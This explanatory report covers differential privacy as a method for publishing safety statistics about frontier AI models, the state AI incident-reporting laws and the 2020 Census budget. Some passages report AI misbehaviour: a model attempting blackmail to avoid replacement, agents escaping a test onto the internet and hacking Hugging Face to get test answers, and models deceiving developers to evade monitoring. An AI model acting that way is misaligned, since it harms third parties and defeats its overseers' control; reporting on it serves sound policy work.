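# Differential privacy as a release rule for public safety statistics about frontier AI models

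## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what is a privacy-loss budget?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on how an organisation publishes statistics about confidential data. A release meets the condition if the published figures would have come out with nearly the same probabilities had any one record been different. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) lists among its users Google, Microsoft and Apple, which apply it to data from their customers' devices. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Differential privacy provides a measure of how much a release discloses, which older methods such as deleting names do not. This measure, called privacy loss, adds up across releases, and the publisher can cap the total in advance by setting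 a privacy-loss budget.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also repeatedly publish information about confidential material. They release evaluation scores and incident counts but keep the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the training data and the users' conversations confidential. Whether a privacy-loss budget could govern such releases depends on what it has to protect. The inventors of differential privacy mostly had in mind a table with one row per person, where the mathematics is easiest to follow.

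### Why totals give away records

A total can reveal private information about one person even though it names nobody. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and sees a regularly updated count of employees in cancer treatment. The count goes up by one on the day a certain person joins the firm. Neither the count nor the hiring date is sensitive alone, but anyone who has both can guess that the new employee has cancer.

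The simplest attack is to subtract one total from another. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker with enough totals can recover most of a dataset even if every total is somewhat wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) goes through the short proof.

Suppose 100 people each have a secret yes or no, and an attacker knows enough about them to tell them apart but doesn't know the secrets. For every subset of the 100, the attacker asks how many have a yes and gets an answer that is off by at most 5. The attacker then writes down any list of 100 yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within 5. At least one such list exists, since the true one fits.

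Suppose the list is wrong about more than 20 people. Then it is wrong in the same direction about at least 11 of them, say 11 people whose true value is yes but whom the list marks as no. One of the questions covered exactly those 11 people. The true count for that question is 11, and the list's count is 0. But both counts are within 5 of the answer the attacker received, so they can differ by at most 10. This is a contradiction, so the list is right about at least 80 people.

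This attack takes 2^100 questions, so nobody will run it. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that uses random questions and a standard optimisation method to find the list. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of people. This attack needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of people, which is 100 for a dataset of 10,000. Some of the researchers behind *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* used attacks of this family against Diffix, a commercial system built to protect the underlying data.

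Some kinds of statistics, including histograms, reveal too little for an attacker to reconstruct the dataset. But preventing reconstruction doesn't necessarily protect anyone. Cohen and colleagues point out that if a publisher computed every figure from a random half of the records, no attacker could rebuild the whole dataset, but the figures might still expose everyone in that half.

### The definition

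Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in exactly one protected unit, meaning the thing whose change the release must hide. The unit is often a person, though it can be something else, such as a conversation or a company. A randomised procedure M satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(epsilon) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + delta.

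When delta is zero, the condition is called "pure" differential privacy, the 2006 version. The condition applies to the procedure that produces the figures, so nobody can verify it by inspecting a published table. It also rules out exact answers, because a procedure with no randomness always gives the same output for x, and if it gives a different output for x′, the ratio of the probabilities is infinite.

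Betting odds make epsilon easier to read. Suppose an attacker who knows every other record thinks there is a 1% chance that one person's answer is yes. Those are odds of 1 to 99. With epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, no output can multiply the odds by more than e, about 2.72. The new odds are at most 2.72 to 99, which is a probability of about 2.7%. The same sum for other values:

| Epsilon | Odds grow at most by a factor of | A 1% suspicion becomes at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most |
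| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe the guarantee equivalently as a limit on how well an attacker can tell from the output whether a given record was in the data. With epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, if false alarms and misses are equally common, the attacker makes each kind of mistake at least 27% of the time.

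The mathematics of differential privacy does not determine the value of epsilon. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, reported a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. It also noted that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, and that protection at the upper end is sometimes not meaningful. A final version replaced the draft in 2025. The Census Bureau's value for its 2020 redistricting file, 19.61 (National Academies, *Assessing the 2020 Census*, 2023), is near the top of that range.

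Delta allows for outputs where the bound on the odds fails. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a slightly stricter variant, in which these outputs together have probability at most delta and the exp(epsilon) bound holds for all others.

A bad output can reveal a person's entire record. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues consider a procedure that picks one record at random and prints it in full. With a million records, each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, so the procedure satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 10⁻⁶, even though it exposes someone every time. Delta therefore has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Steinke's example of a small delta, 10⁻⁶, is small enough for a few thousand records but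 not for a few million.

### Sensitivity and noise

The amount of noise a statistic needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one protected unit can change it. A count of people with some property has sensitivity 1, and the proportion of such people among n has sensitivity 1/n. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity until the publisher caps each income. Sensitivity is the maximum over all possible pairs of neighbouring datasets, so it doesn't depend on the actual data. Dwork and colleagues describe it as a fact about the statistic, unlike epsilon, which people choose as a matter of policy.

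Sensitivity depends on what "differ in one unit" means. Dwork and colleagues form a neighbouring dataset by altering one record. In a histogram, that can move a person from one bin to another, which changes two counts by 1 each, so the sensitivity is 2 however many bins there are. The National Academies instead delete a record, which changes one count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. A bigger choice is whether to protect a single record or everything that one user contributed, a distinction drawn in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). Two publishers who choose differently can quote the same epsilon and delta but protect quite different things.

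The standard way to achieve pure differential privacy is to add noise from the Laplace distribution with scale sensitivity/epsilon. The density of this noise at y is proportional to exp(−|y|/scale), so it peaks at zero and falls by a constant factor with each equal step away from zero. For a count with sensitivity 1, the scale is 1/epsilon. Changing one record shifts the distribution of the noisy count by at most 1, so the density at any given output changes by a factor of at most exp(epsilon), which satisfies the definition of pure differential privacy.

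The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. At epsilon = 1, Laplace noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, whether the true count is 6 or 60,000. This noise barely affects large totals but can make small ones useless.

### Adding up the loss

Suppose the publisher releases two statistics from the same data, with independent noise. The probability of a given pair of outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities. If changing one unit changes the first probability by a factor of at most exp(epsilon₁) and the second by at most exp(epsilon₂), it changes the product by a factor of at most exp(epsilon₁ + epsilon₂). The epsilons therefore add, which is the simplest form of composition and makes a budget possible. Ten releases at epsilon = 0.1 use up a total of 1, so a publisher who set the cap at 1 has to stop releasing statistics from that data.

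Dwork and colleagues already used the phrase "privacy budget", and they proved that the accounting holds even when an adversary picks each question after seeing the previous answers. Their server can refuse a question that would exceed the limit. The refusal reveals nothing about the data, because it depends only on the sensitivity of the questions. As Steinke says, giving one figure a bigger share of the budget makes it more accurate and the others less accurate, so somebody has to judge which figures matter most.

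Reusing a published noisy count adds no privacy loss, provided that nobody goes back to the original data. Such reuse is called post-processing, and it includes rounding the count, plotting it, dividing it by another published noisy count or reprinting it every month. Publishing a new count with fresh noise from the same data does add to the loss.

Under pure differential privacy, no general accounting rule can be tighter than adding up the privacy losses of each release. Steinke gives an example with Laplace noise in which k releases reach the full sum. This worst case occurs only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^−k. With 100 releases, that is about 10^−30, so plain addition accounts for an event that will almost certainly never happen. If the guarantee may ignore events of tiny probability, as the parameter delta allows, the same noise gives a much smaller total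 privacy loss.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, worked out a convenient way to do this, zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. It is the variant that the 2020 census used. The idea is to track the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under x and its probability under x′. Pure differential privacy puts a hard ceiling on this number. zCDP lets it vary, as long as large values are rare. Formally, a procedure satisfies rho-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and all alpha > 1,

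D_alpha(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ rho · alpha,

where D_alpha is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Roughly, the privacy loss has to be no wilder than a bell curve with mean rho and variance 2·rho.

The natural noise for zCDP is Gaussian, the ordinary bell curve. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ costs

rho = sensitivity² / (2σ²).

The rhos of separate releases add, just as epsilons do, and post-processing is free here too. To get back to the more familiar parameters, Bun and Steinke start from the fact that the privacy loss exceeds rho + t with probability at most exp(−t²/(4·rho)). Setting that probability equal to delta and solving for t gives

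epsilon = rho + 2√(rho · ln(1/delta)).

One value of rho therefore corresponds to a curve of epsilon and delta pairs. At rho = 2, epsilon is 12.5 for delta = 10⁻⁶ and 14.9 for delta = 10⁻⁹. An epsilon from this formula means little unless the publisher also states the delta.

Groups of units get weaker protection than single units. A dataset that differs in k units is k steps away, and under pure differential privacy each step can contribute another factor of exp(epsilon), so the group's loss is k times epsilon. Under zCDP it is k² times rho, because the group can shift the statistic k times as far and the formula squares the shift. At epsilon = 1, a family of five has the protection that one person would have at epsilon = 5, which raises the figure in the table above from 2.7% to 60%. A nonzero delta can weaken group protection further. According to Bun and Steinke, the (epsilon, delta)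 guarantee becomes empty for groups on the order of ln(1/delta)/epsilon units, or about 14 units at epsilon = 1 and delta = 10⁻⁶.

The same reasoning sets a lower limit on useful values of epsilon. Any two datasets of n records differ in at most n records. Dwork and colleagues observe that if epsilon is much smaller than 1/n, even completely different datasets produce nearly the same outputs, which makes the statistic worthless. This limit hardly matters for a million records, but for a dataset of five it rules out an epsilon much below 0.2.

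### A count published 100 times

Suppose a publisher releases a count with sensitivity 1 from the same data 100 times, each time adding fresh noise with standard deviation 5.

With Laplace noise, the standard deviation is √2 times the scale, so the scale is 5/√2, about 3.54. Each release has an epsilon of 1/3.54, or 0.283, and 100 of them add up to 28.3. (The 2006 paper gives the standard deviation as the scale itself, without the √2. Anyone who follows it there will get 20.)

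With Gaussian noise, each release uses rho = 1/(2 · 25) = 0.02 of the privacy-loss budget, so 100 releases use 2. At delta = 10⁻⁶, a rho of 2 converts to an epsilon of 2 + 2√(2 · 13.8), or about 12.5.

Only part of the drop in epsilon from 28.3 to 12.5 comes from changing the noise. Bun and Steinke also prove that any procedure satisfying pure epsilon-differential privacy satisfies zCDP with rho = epsilon²/2. By this result, each Laplace release has a rho of 0.04, and the total rho of 4 converts to an epsilon of 18.9.

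| Noise, standard deviation 5 | Accounting | Total epsilon | Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace | Add the epsilons | 28.3 | 0 |
| Laplace | zCDP | 18.9 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Gaussian | zCDP | 12.5 | 10⁻⁶ |

More than half of the improvement, then, comes from better bookkeeping on identical noise, in exchange for a nonzero delta.

An epsilon of 12.5 allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 270,000, but an attacker in this example usually learns much less than that. The best strategy is to average the 100 Gaussian releases, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who knows every other record, and starts at 50:50 on the last one, has to decide between two totals that are 1 apart, and guesses correctly about 84% of the time. That is poor protection, but the attacker is still far from certain. The two figures differ so much because the converted epsilon describes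 very unlucky outputs, down to a probability of one in a million, while 84% is an average. A large epsilon from a zCDP calculation therefore doesn't prove that a release exposes anyone, but it gives little assurance on its own, so the publisher needs to look at rho or at the attacker's error rates. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, interpret the 2020 census parameters through both an attacker's beliefs and error rates.

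To bring the total down to epsilon = 1, the publisher would need to add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 141 to each release if the epsilons simply add, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 54 at delta = 10⁻⁶. For a fixed budget, the noise needed per release grows in proportion to the number of releases under simple addition, and roughly with the square root of that number under zCDP.

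Both calculations assume that one unit can affect all 100 figures, as a person who stays in the dataset throughout can. If the figures are monthly counts of new events and each unit can appear in only one month, changing a unit's answer from yes to no moves only one figure, and the whole series causes no more privacy loss than a single release. Steinke makes the more general point that the noise can follow the combined sensitivity of the series when no neighbouring datasets differ on every statistic. If the count never changes, the publisher can release it once, at rho = 0.02, and reprint it 99 times with no further privacy loss.

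### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy covers only what people can learn from the release. It doesn't protect the raw data in storage, so the budget doesn't limit what someone who breaks into the publisher's systems can learn. Software can also fail to implement the mathematics correctly. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a flaw in many programs that generate Laplace noise. Computers round decimal numbers unevenly, and the pattern of possible outputs can reveal the true value after a few queries.

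The more basic limit is that the guarantee doesn't stop people from learning facts about the population and applying them to individuals. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a database shows that smoking is associated with heart disease, so anyone who knows that X smokes will raise their estimate of X's risk. X may well object, especially if an insurer draws that conclusion. But the statistics would have shown the same association without X's record, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss of X's privacy.

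This is why the betting odds above assumed an attacker who already knew all the other records. If the attacker knows less, their beliefs about X can shift by much more than exp(epsilon), because they also learn about everyone else from the release. No useful release could prevent that for all possible prior knowledge. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) therefore compares what the attacker concludes after a release computed with X's data to what they would have concluded after one computed without it. Differential privacy keeps those two conclusions close, whatever the attacker knew beforehand.

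Other people's records can reveal information about X in the same way. If everyone in a household has the same illness, the rest of the family's data may be enough to infer X's diagnosis, and a guarantee that covers only individuals allows this inference. To prevent it, the publisher has to make the household the protected unit. Otherwise, the household gets only the weaker guarantee that applies to a group.

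## Which safety statistics about frontier models are published, and what are they not allowed to reveal?

In a table about people, the natural unit to protect is the person or the household. Safety statistics about frontier models have no such obvious unit, because different statistics are based on test questions, conversations, user accounts, incidents and sometimes whole companies.

### Four kinds of statistic

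Evaluation scores describe a single model. A developer or an outside tester runs the model many times on a set of tasks and publishes how often it behaved in a certain way. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which an engineer was about to replace the model with a more capable one that shared its values. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

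Usage and enforcement counts describe what one developer's users do and how the developer responds. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also publishes the number of reports it sends to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, which was 75,027 in the first half of 2025.

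Developers also publish counts of their own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Statistics can also come from a single incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The research nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local's summary of its findings.

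Totals across several developers are the least established kind. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's announcement of his latest AI proposals, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. This rough total has no exact number, period or definition. Three state laws will soon require something more systematic.

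| Statistic | Records behind it | When a new figure usually appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation score for one model | Results on individual test questions or runs | With a new model or version |
| One developer's usage and enforcement counts | Users' conversations and accounts | At intervals the developer chooses |
| One developer's incident count | Incidents at that company | After an incident or an internal review |
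| Total over several developers | Incidents at all the companies | Every year, under the state laws |

### What California collects and what it may publish

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. Its rules on incidents are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members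 of the public can also file reports.

Large developers must also send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Both kinds of submission go through a confidential portal.

The public can't obtain these documents by request because Section 22757.13 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from employees from the California Public Records Act. Officials may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security.

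Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES will release an annual report to the Legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit it from publishing.

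The statute doesn't name a method for meeting both demands. Statistical agencies have three broad options: withholding some figures (suppression), publishing less detail (coarsening) and adding random values (noise infusion). The phrase "anonymized and aggregated" suggests the first two, but the section doesn't rule out noise. It also sets no minimum number of incidents or companies per figure, so removing names may hide little when only a few companies could be behind a total. CalMatters (2025) raised the opposite concern, that anonymity will limit what the public learns about particular models, although the report may help show how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction.

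Under the section, each report covers incidents reviewed "since the preceding report", so an incident should normally enter only one year's total. If the protected unit is the incident, a series of annual totals uses no more of the privacy-loss budget than a single total, as with the monthly counts of new events described earlier. If the unit is the company, the loss adds up for as long as the series continues, because a company can have incidents every year.

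No California report is available yet. The entry for *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports lists January 1, 2027 as the first due date and showed no filing as of August 2026.

### The official count may be close to zero

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four categories:

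- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

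Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The first, for example, covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone is hurt.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much this leaves out. Arnold and Llerena found each element of the fourth category uncertain. The agents may have been deceptive or may just have used every available means to complete the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, but not to elicit an attack on a real company. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the monetary damage was limited. According to Mission Local, a Cal OES official said at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The committee chair said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

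The governor's office can speak of dozens of incidents while the official total for the same period may be zero, one or two. Differential privacy works badly for counts this small. Suppose Cal OES reviewed two incidents and published the count with Laplace noise at epsilon = 1, treating the incident as the protected unit. The published figure would be off by two or more about 14% of the time, enough to turn two incidents into zero or four. This noise is calibrated to hide one incident, and hiding a company that might have had several would take more noise.

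### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a similar law on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Both states copied California's basic arrangement, in which the state receives confidential reports and publishes an anonymised total.

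| | Normal deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | First annual total due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | Cal OES | January 1, 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | January 1, 2029 |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and bars the same kinds of information from the annual report. The New York report can contain more than California's, including recommended changes to the law and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety.

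New York also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law doesn't require a numerical score. The developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that added noise to a published risk figure would probably need to disclose the noise to be safe under that rule.

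The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires more outside checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of what they publish. Developers can restrict the auditor's note-taking and require it to read documents on site. The public gets a redacted copy of the audit report, while any copies of the full report and the auditor's working papers that the state holds are exempt from freedom of information requests. The Act protects secrets by limiting who sees the exact information, rather than by releasing an inexact version to everyone as differential privacy would.

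The same incident could be reportable in all three states that publish totals, since their definitions match and New York's law covers any frontier model operating in the state. If each state published its total with independent noise at epsilon = 1, the incident's combined privacy loss could reach 3. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular incident had happened could then raise that estimate to as much as 17%, compared with at most 2.7% under one state's guarantee. Each state could stay within its own privacy budget without knowing the combined loss.

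In the EU, most of the information goes to the regulator. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. Companies that sign the Code give the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report before putting a model on the market. They also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

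The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for companies to publish summaries of these safety reports, with sensitive commercial information removed, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The commitments bind the companies, so they don't oblige the AI Office to publish annual totals like the American ones. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, which could give US officials European incident data without making it public.

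The reporting sections of the three state laws don't mention differential privacy, and no law or published proposal appears to prescribe it for safety statistics about frontier models. The idea is extrapolated from official statistics, mainly the 2020 census. Legislators have set goals that such a method might serve but left the choice of method to the agencies.

### Proposals to widen the reporting

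California may soon collect much more information about safety incidents. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended expanding incident reporting, along with state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing and the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The announcement doesn't list which incidents would become reportable. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California still has to make under its current law.

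Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover events that change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their own reports, so that they aren't punished for finding problems.

A wider definition of an incident would make noisy totals more useful, because the counts would be larger relative to the noise. The gain would be smaller if one company accounted for most of the incidents and the publisher wanted to protect companies.

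Even an accurate total would answer few of the questions that Arnold and Llerena think matter about the Hugging Face attack: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Answering these questions requires describing one identifiable event. Arnold and Llerena also argue that outside experts, including employees of competing companies, understood the attack better because they could discuss it in public. Anonymised totals can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they are a poor substitute for that kind of scrutiny.

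### Who has something to protect

The most familiar interest is users' privacy. Usage statistics come from users' conversations, some of them about suicide or crime, and an incident report may concern someone who was injured. Yet the states' lists of what an annual report must not compromise don't mention personal privacy, which is covered only by the general ban on publishing what other laws prohibit. These laws therefore leave personal privacy, the interest that differential privacy fits best, mostly to other statutes.

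Developers want to protect their weights, training data and other trade secrets. All three laws explicitly name trade secrets and cybersecurity. Developers can't keep their training data entirely secret, however, because another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires companies to disclose some details about it, as CalMatters notes.

Evaluators need to keep their test questions and answers secret, since a score means little if the model has already seen them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. The state laws protect the trade secrets of "a frontier developer", a term that doesn't clearly cover an independent organisation that writes tests.

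Employees who report problems also have an interest in not being identified. California keeps their reports out of public records, but a detailed enough description of an incident could still point to the few people who knew about it.

The public wants information about the risks, but it also has an interest in keeping some of that information from attackers. If an annual report showed that most escapes had exploited the same flaw in a widely used program, it could help someone carry out the next attack. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because the pattern would show up with or without any one incident. An agency using it would still have to check the report for dangerous content before releasing it.

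## How did the 2020 Census set, divide and track its budget?

The state AI laws leave agencies to choose how they protect confidential records. The US Census Bureau had a similar choice before the 2020 census. It picked a privacy-loss budget, published its size and argued about it with users of its data for years. Software called the Disclosure Avoidance System enforced the budget. In June 2026 the Bureau's parent department banned the method.

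### Why the Bureau gave up swapping

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. Before making its tables, it exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, so that readers couldn't be sure an unusual family in a table really lived there. The Bureau had to keep the details secret for this to work. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, object that users therefore couldn't account for the distortion. With swapping, the Bureau also had no way to add up the disclosure across tables.

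The Bureau's other argument came from an experimental reconstruction attack on its own 2010 tables. A Bureau team gave a large set of the published counts to optimisation software, which produced a list of about 309 million people consistent with those counts, with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each person. The list was right for 46.5% of the population (Su, Su and Wang, 2024, *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*). The Bureau put the share at 71% if ages could be off by a year. The team then linked the list to commercial databases to attach names, and checked the results against the confidential responses. It correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

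Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the Census Bureau's reconstruction experiment to a clinical trial without a control group in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022). On a block with many residents, a randomly chosen age and sex will often match somebody. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated such guesses, assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block, and got about 41% right. If guessing does nearly as well as the reconstruction, the reconstruction's 46.5% match rate is weak evidence of what the tables disclosed.

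A later Bureau study, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), answered this objection. It found that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one reconstruction fit the published tables, so an attacker could tell that it was exact. In those blocks, 3.4 million people differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity, and an attacker could infer their answers with 95% accuracy. Guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of them, so chance can't explain that accuracy. The 2023 study is much better evidence than the original headline number, although it doesn't show that anyone outside the Bureau has carried out the attack.

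### How the TopDown Algorithm works

The first product released under the new system was the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts. It reports counts of people in each block by type of residence (8 categories), voting age (2), Hispanic origin (2) and race (63), which makes 2,016 cells per block. The 5.9 million blocks have almost 12 billion cells for about 331 million people, so nearly all the cells are zero.

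The TopDown Algorithm first takes noisy counts separately for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. At each level it takes several sets of counts, such as the total population, the population by race, and the full 2,016-way breakdown. It adds whole-number noise from a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution, which avoids the rounding flaw that affects many programs for Laplace noise. Each person appears in the counts at every level, so the total rho is the sum of the rhos for every set of counts at every level. The Bureau first divided this total among the levels, then divided each level's share among its sets of counts.

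| Level | Share of the persons budget | Rho | Rho in the April 2021 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| State | 35.1% | 0.899 | 0.157 |
| County | 10.9% | 0.279 | 0.080 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 0.429 | 0.052 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 0.784 | 0.176 |
| Block | 4.0% | 0.103 | 0.532 |

County populations show how a share of the budget determines the amount of noise. The total-population question got 76% of the county share, a rho of 0.213. Changing one record can move a person from one county to another, which changes two counts by 1 each, so the combined sensitivity is √2. Under the formula for Gaussian noise, rho is then 1/σ², which gives a σ of about 2.2 people and an average error of about 1.7. When the Bureau ran the final settings on its 2010 data, county totals were off by 1.75 people on average, and the error was about the same in the largest counties as in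 the smallest.

The state share is large because, even though state totals are exact, in most states the algorithm has to estimate how the population divides between American Indian and Alaska Native areas and the rest of the state. This estimate used about a third of the entire persons budget. Tribal areas often cut across counties and tracts, so calculating their populations by adding up many noisy pieces would have been much less accurate.

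The noisy counts don't fit together. Some are negative, and the counties in a state don't add up to the state. The second phase repairs this from the top down:

1. For the nation, the algorithm finds the table of non-negative numbers that best fits the noisy national counts. It gives more weight to counts with less noise.
2. It rounds this table to whole numbers and fixes it.
3. It fits all the states together in the same way, with the extra condition that they add up to the national table.
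4. It repeats this for the counties within each state and so on down to the blocks.
5. It writes out one artificial record per person, and the Bureau's ordinary software makes the published tables from these records.

This phase is post-processing and uses no budget, but it affects accuracy. Noise is as likely to be negative as positive, and removing the negative values pushes small counts up. Since the totals are fixed, larger counts must fall. In the 2010 test run, the algorithm gave blocks with no residents an average of 2.7 people. Abowd and colleagues attribute this bias entirely to the requirement for non-negative records, since the noisy counts are unbiased. They reduced it by fitting totals before details. In an early version of the rounding step, a larger budget sometimes made the results worse.

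### Totals published exactly

The Census Bureau added no noise to three kinds of figures: the total population of each state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico; the number of housing units on each block; and the number and type of occupied "group quarters" (such as prisons, dormitories and nursing homes) on each block. The Constitution requires an actual count for dividing House seats among the states. The Bureau treated the other two kinds as public information, partly because it shows local governments the address counts so they can correct them.

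Since exact figures have no finite epsilon, the Bureau's accounting leaves them out, and its published budget covers only the noisy figures.

Even an attacker who knows very little can use the exact figures to rule out some facts about a person. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person whose block has no occupied nursing home. Anyone who knows the person's block can infer that they don't live in a nursing home. This inference is harmless in most cases, but the noise doesn't prevent it.

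Quality control also departed from the strict definition of differential privacy. Bureau staff compared the output with the confidential data and could refer surprising errors to their superiors. Any decision to change a release after such a comparison would have depended on the confidential data in a way the budget did not count. Reviewers flagged no such errors in the redistricting file.

### Who set the budget, and why it went up

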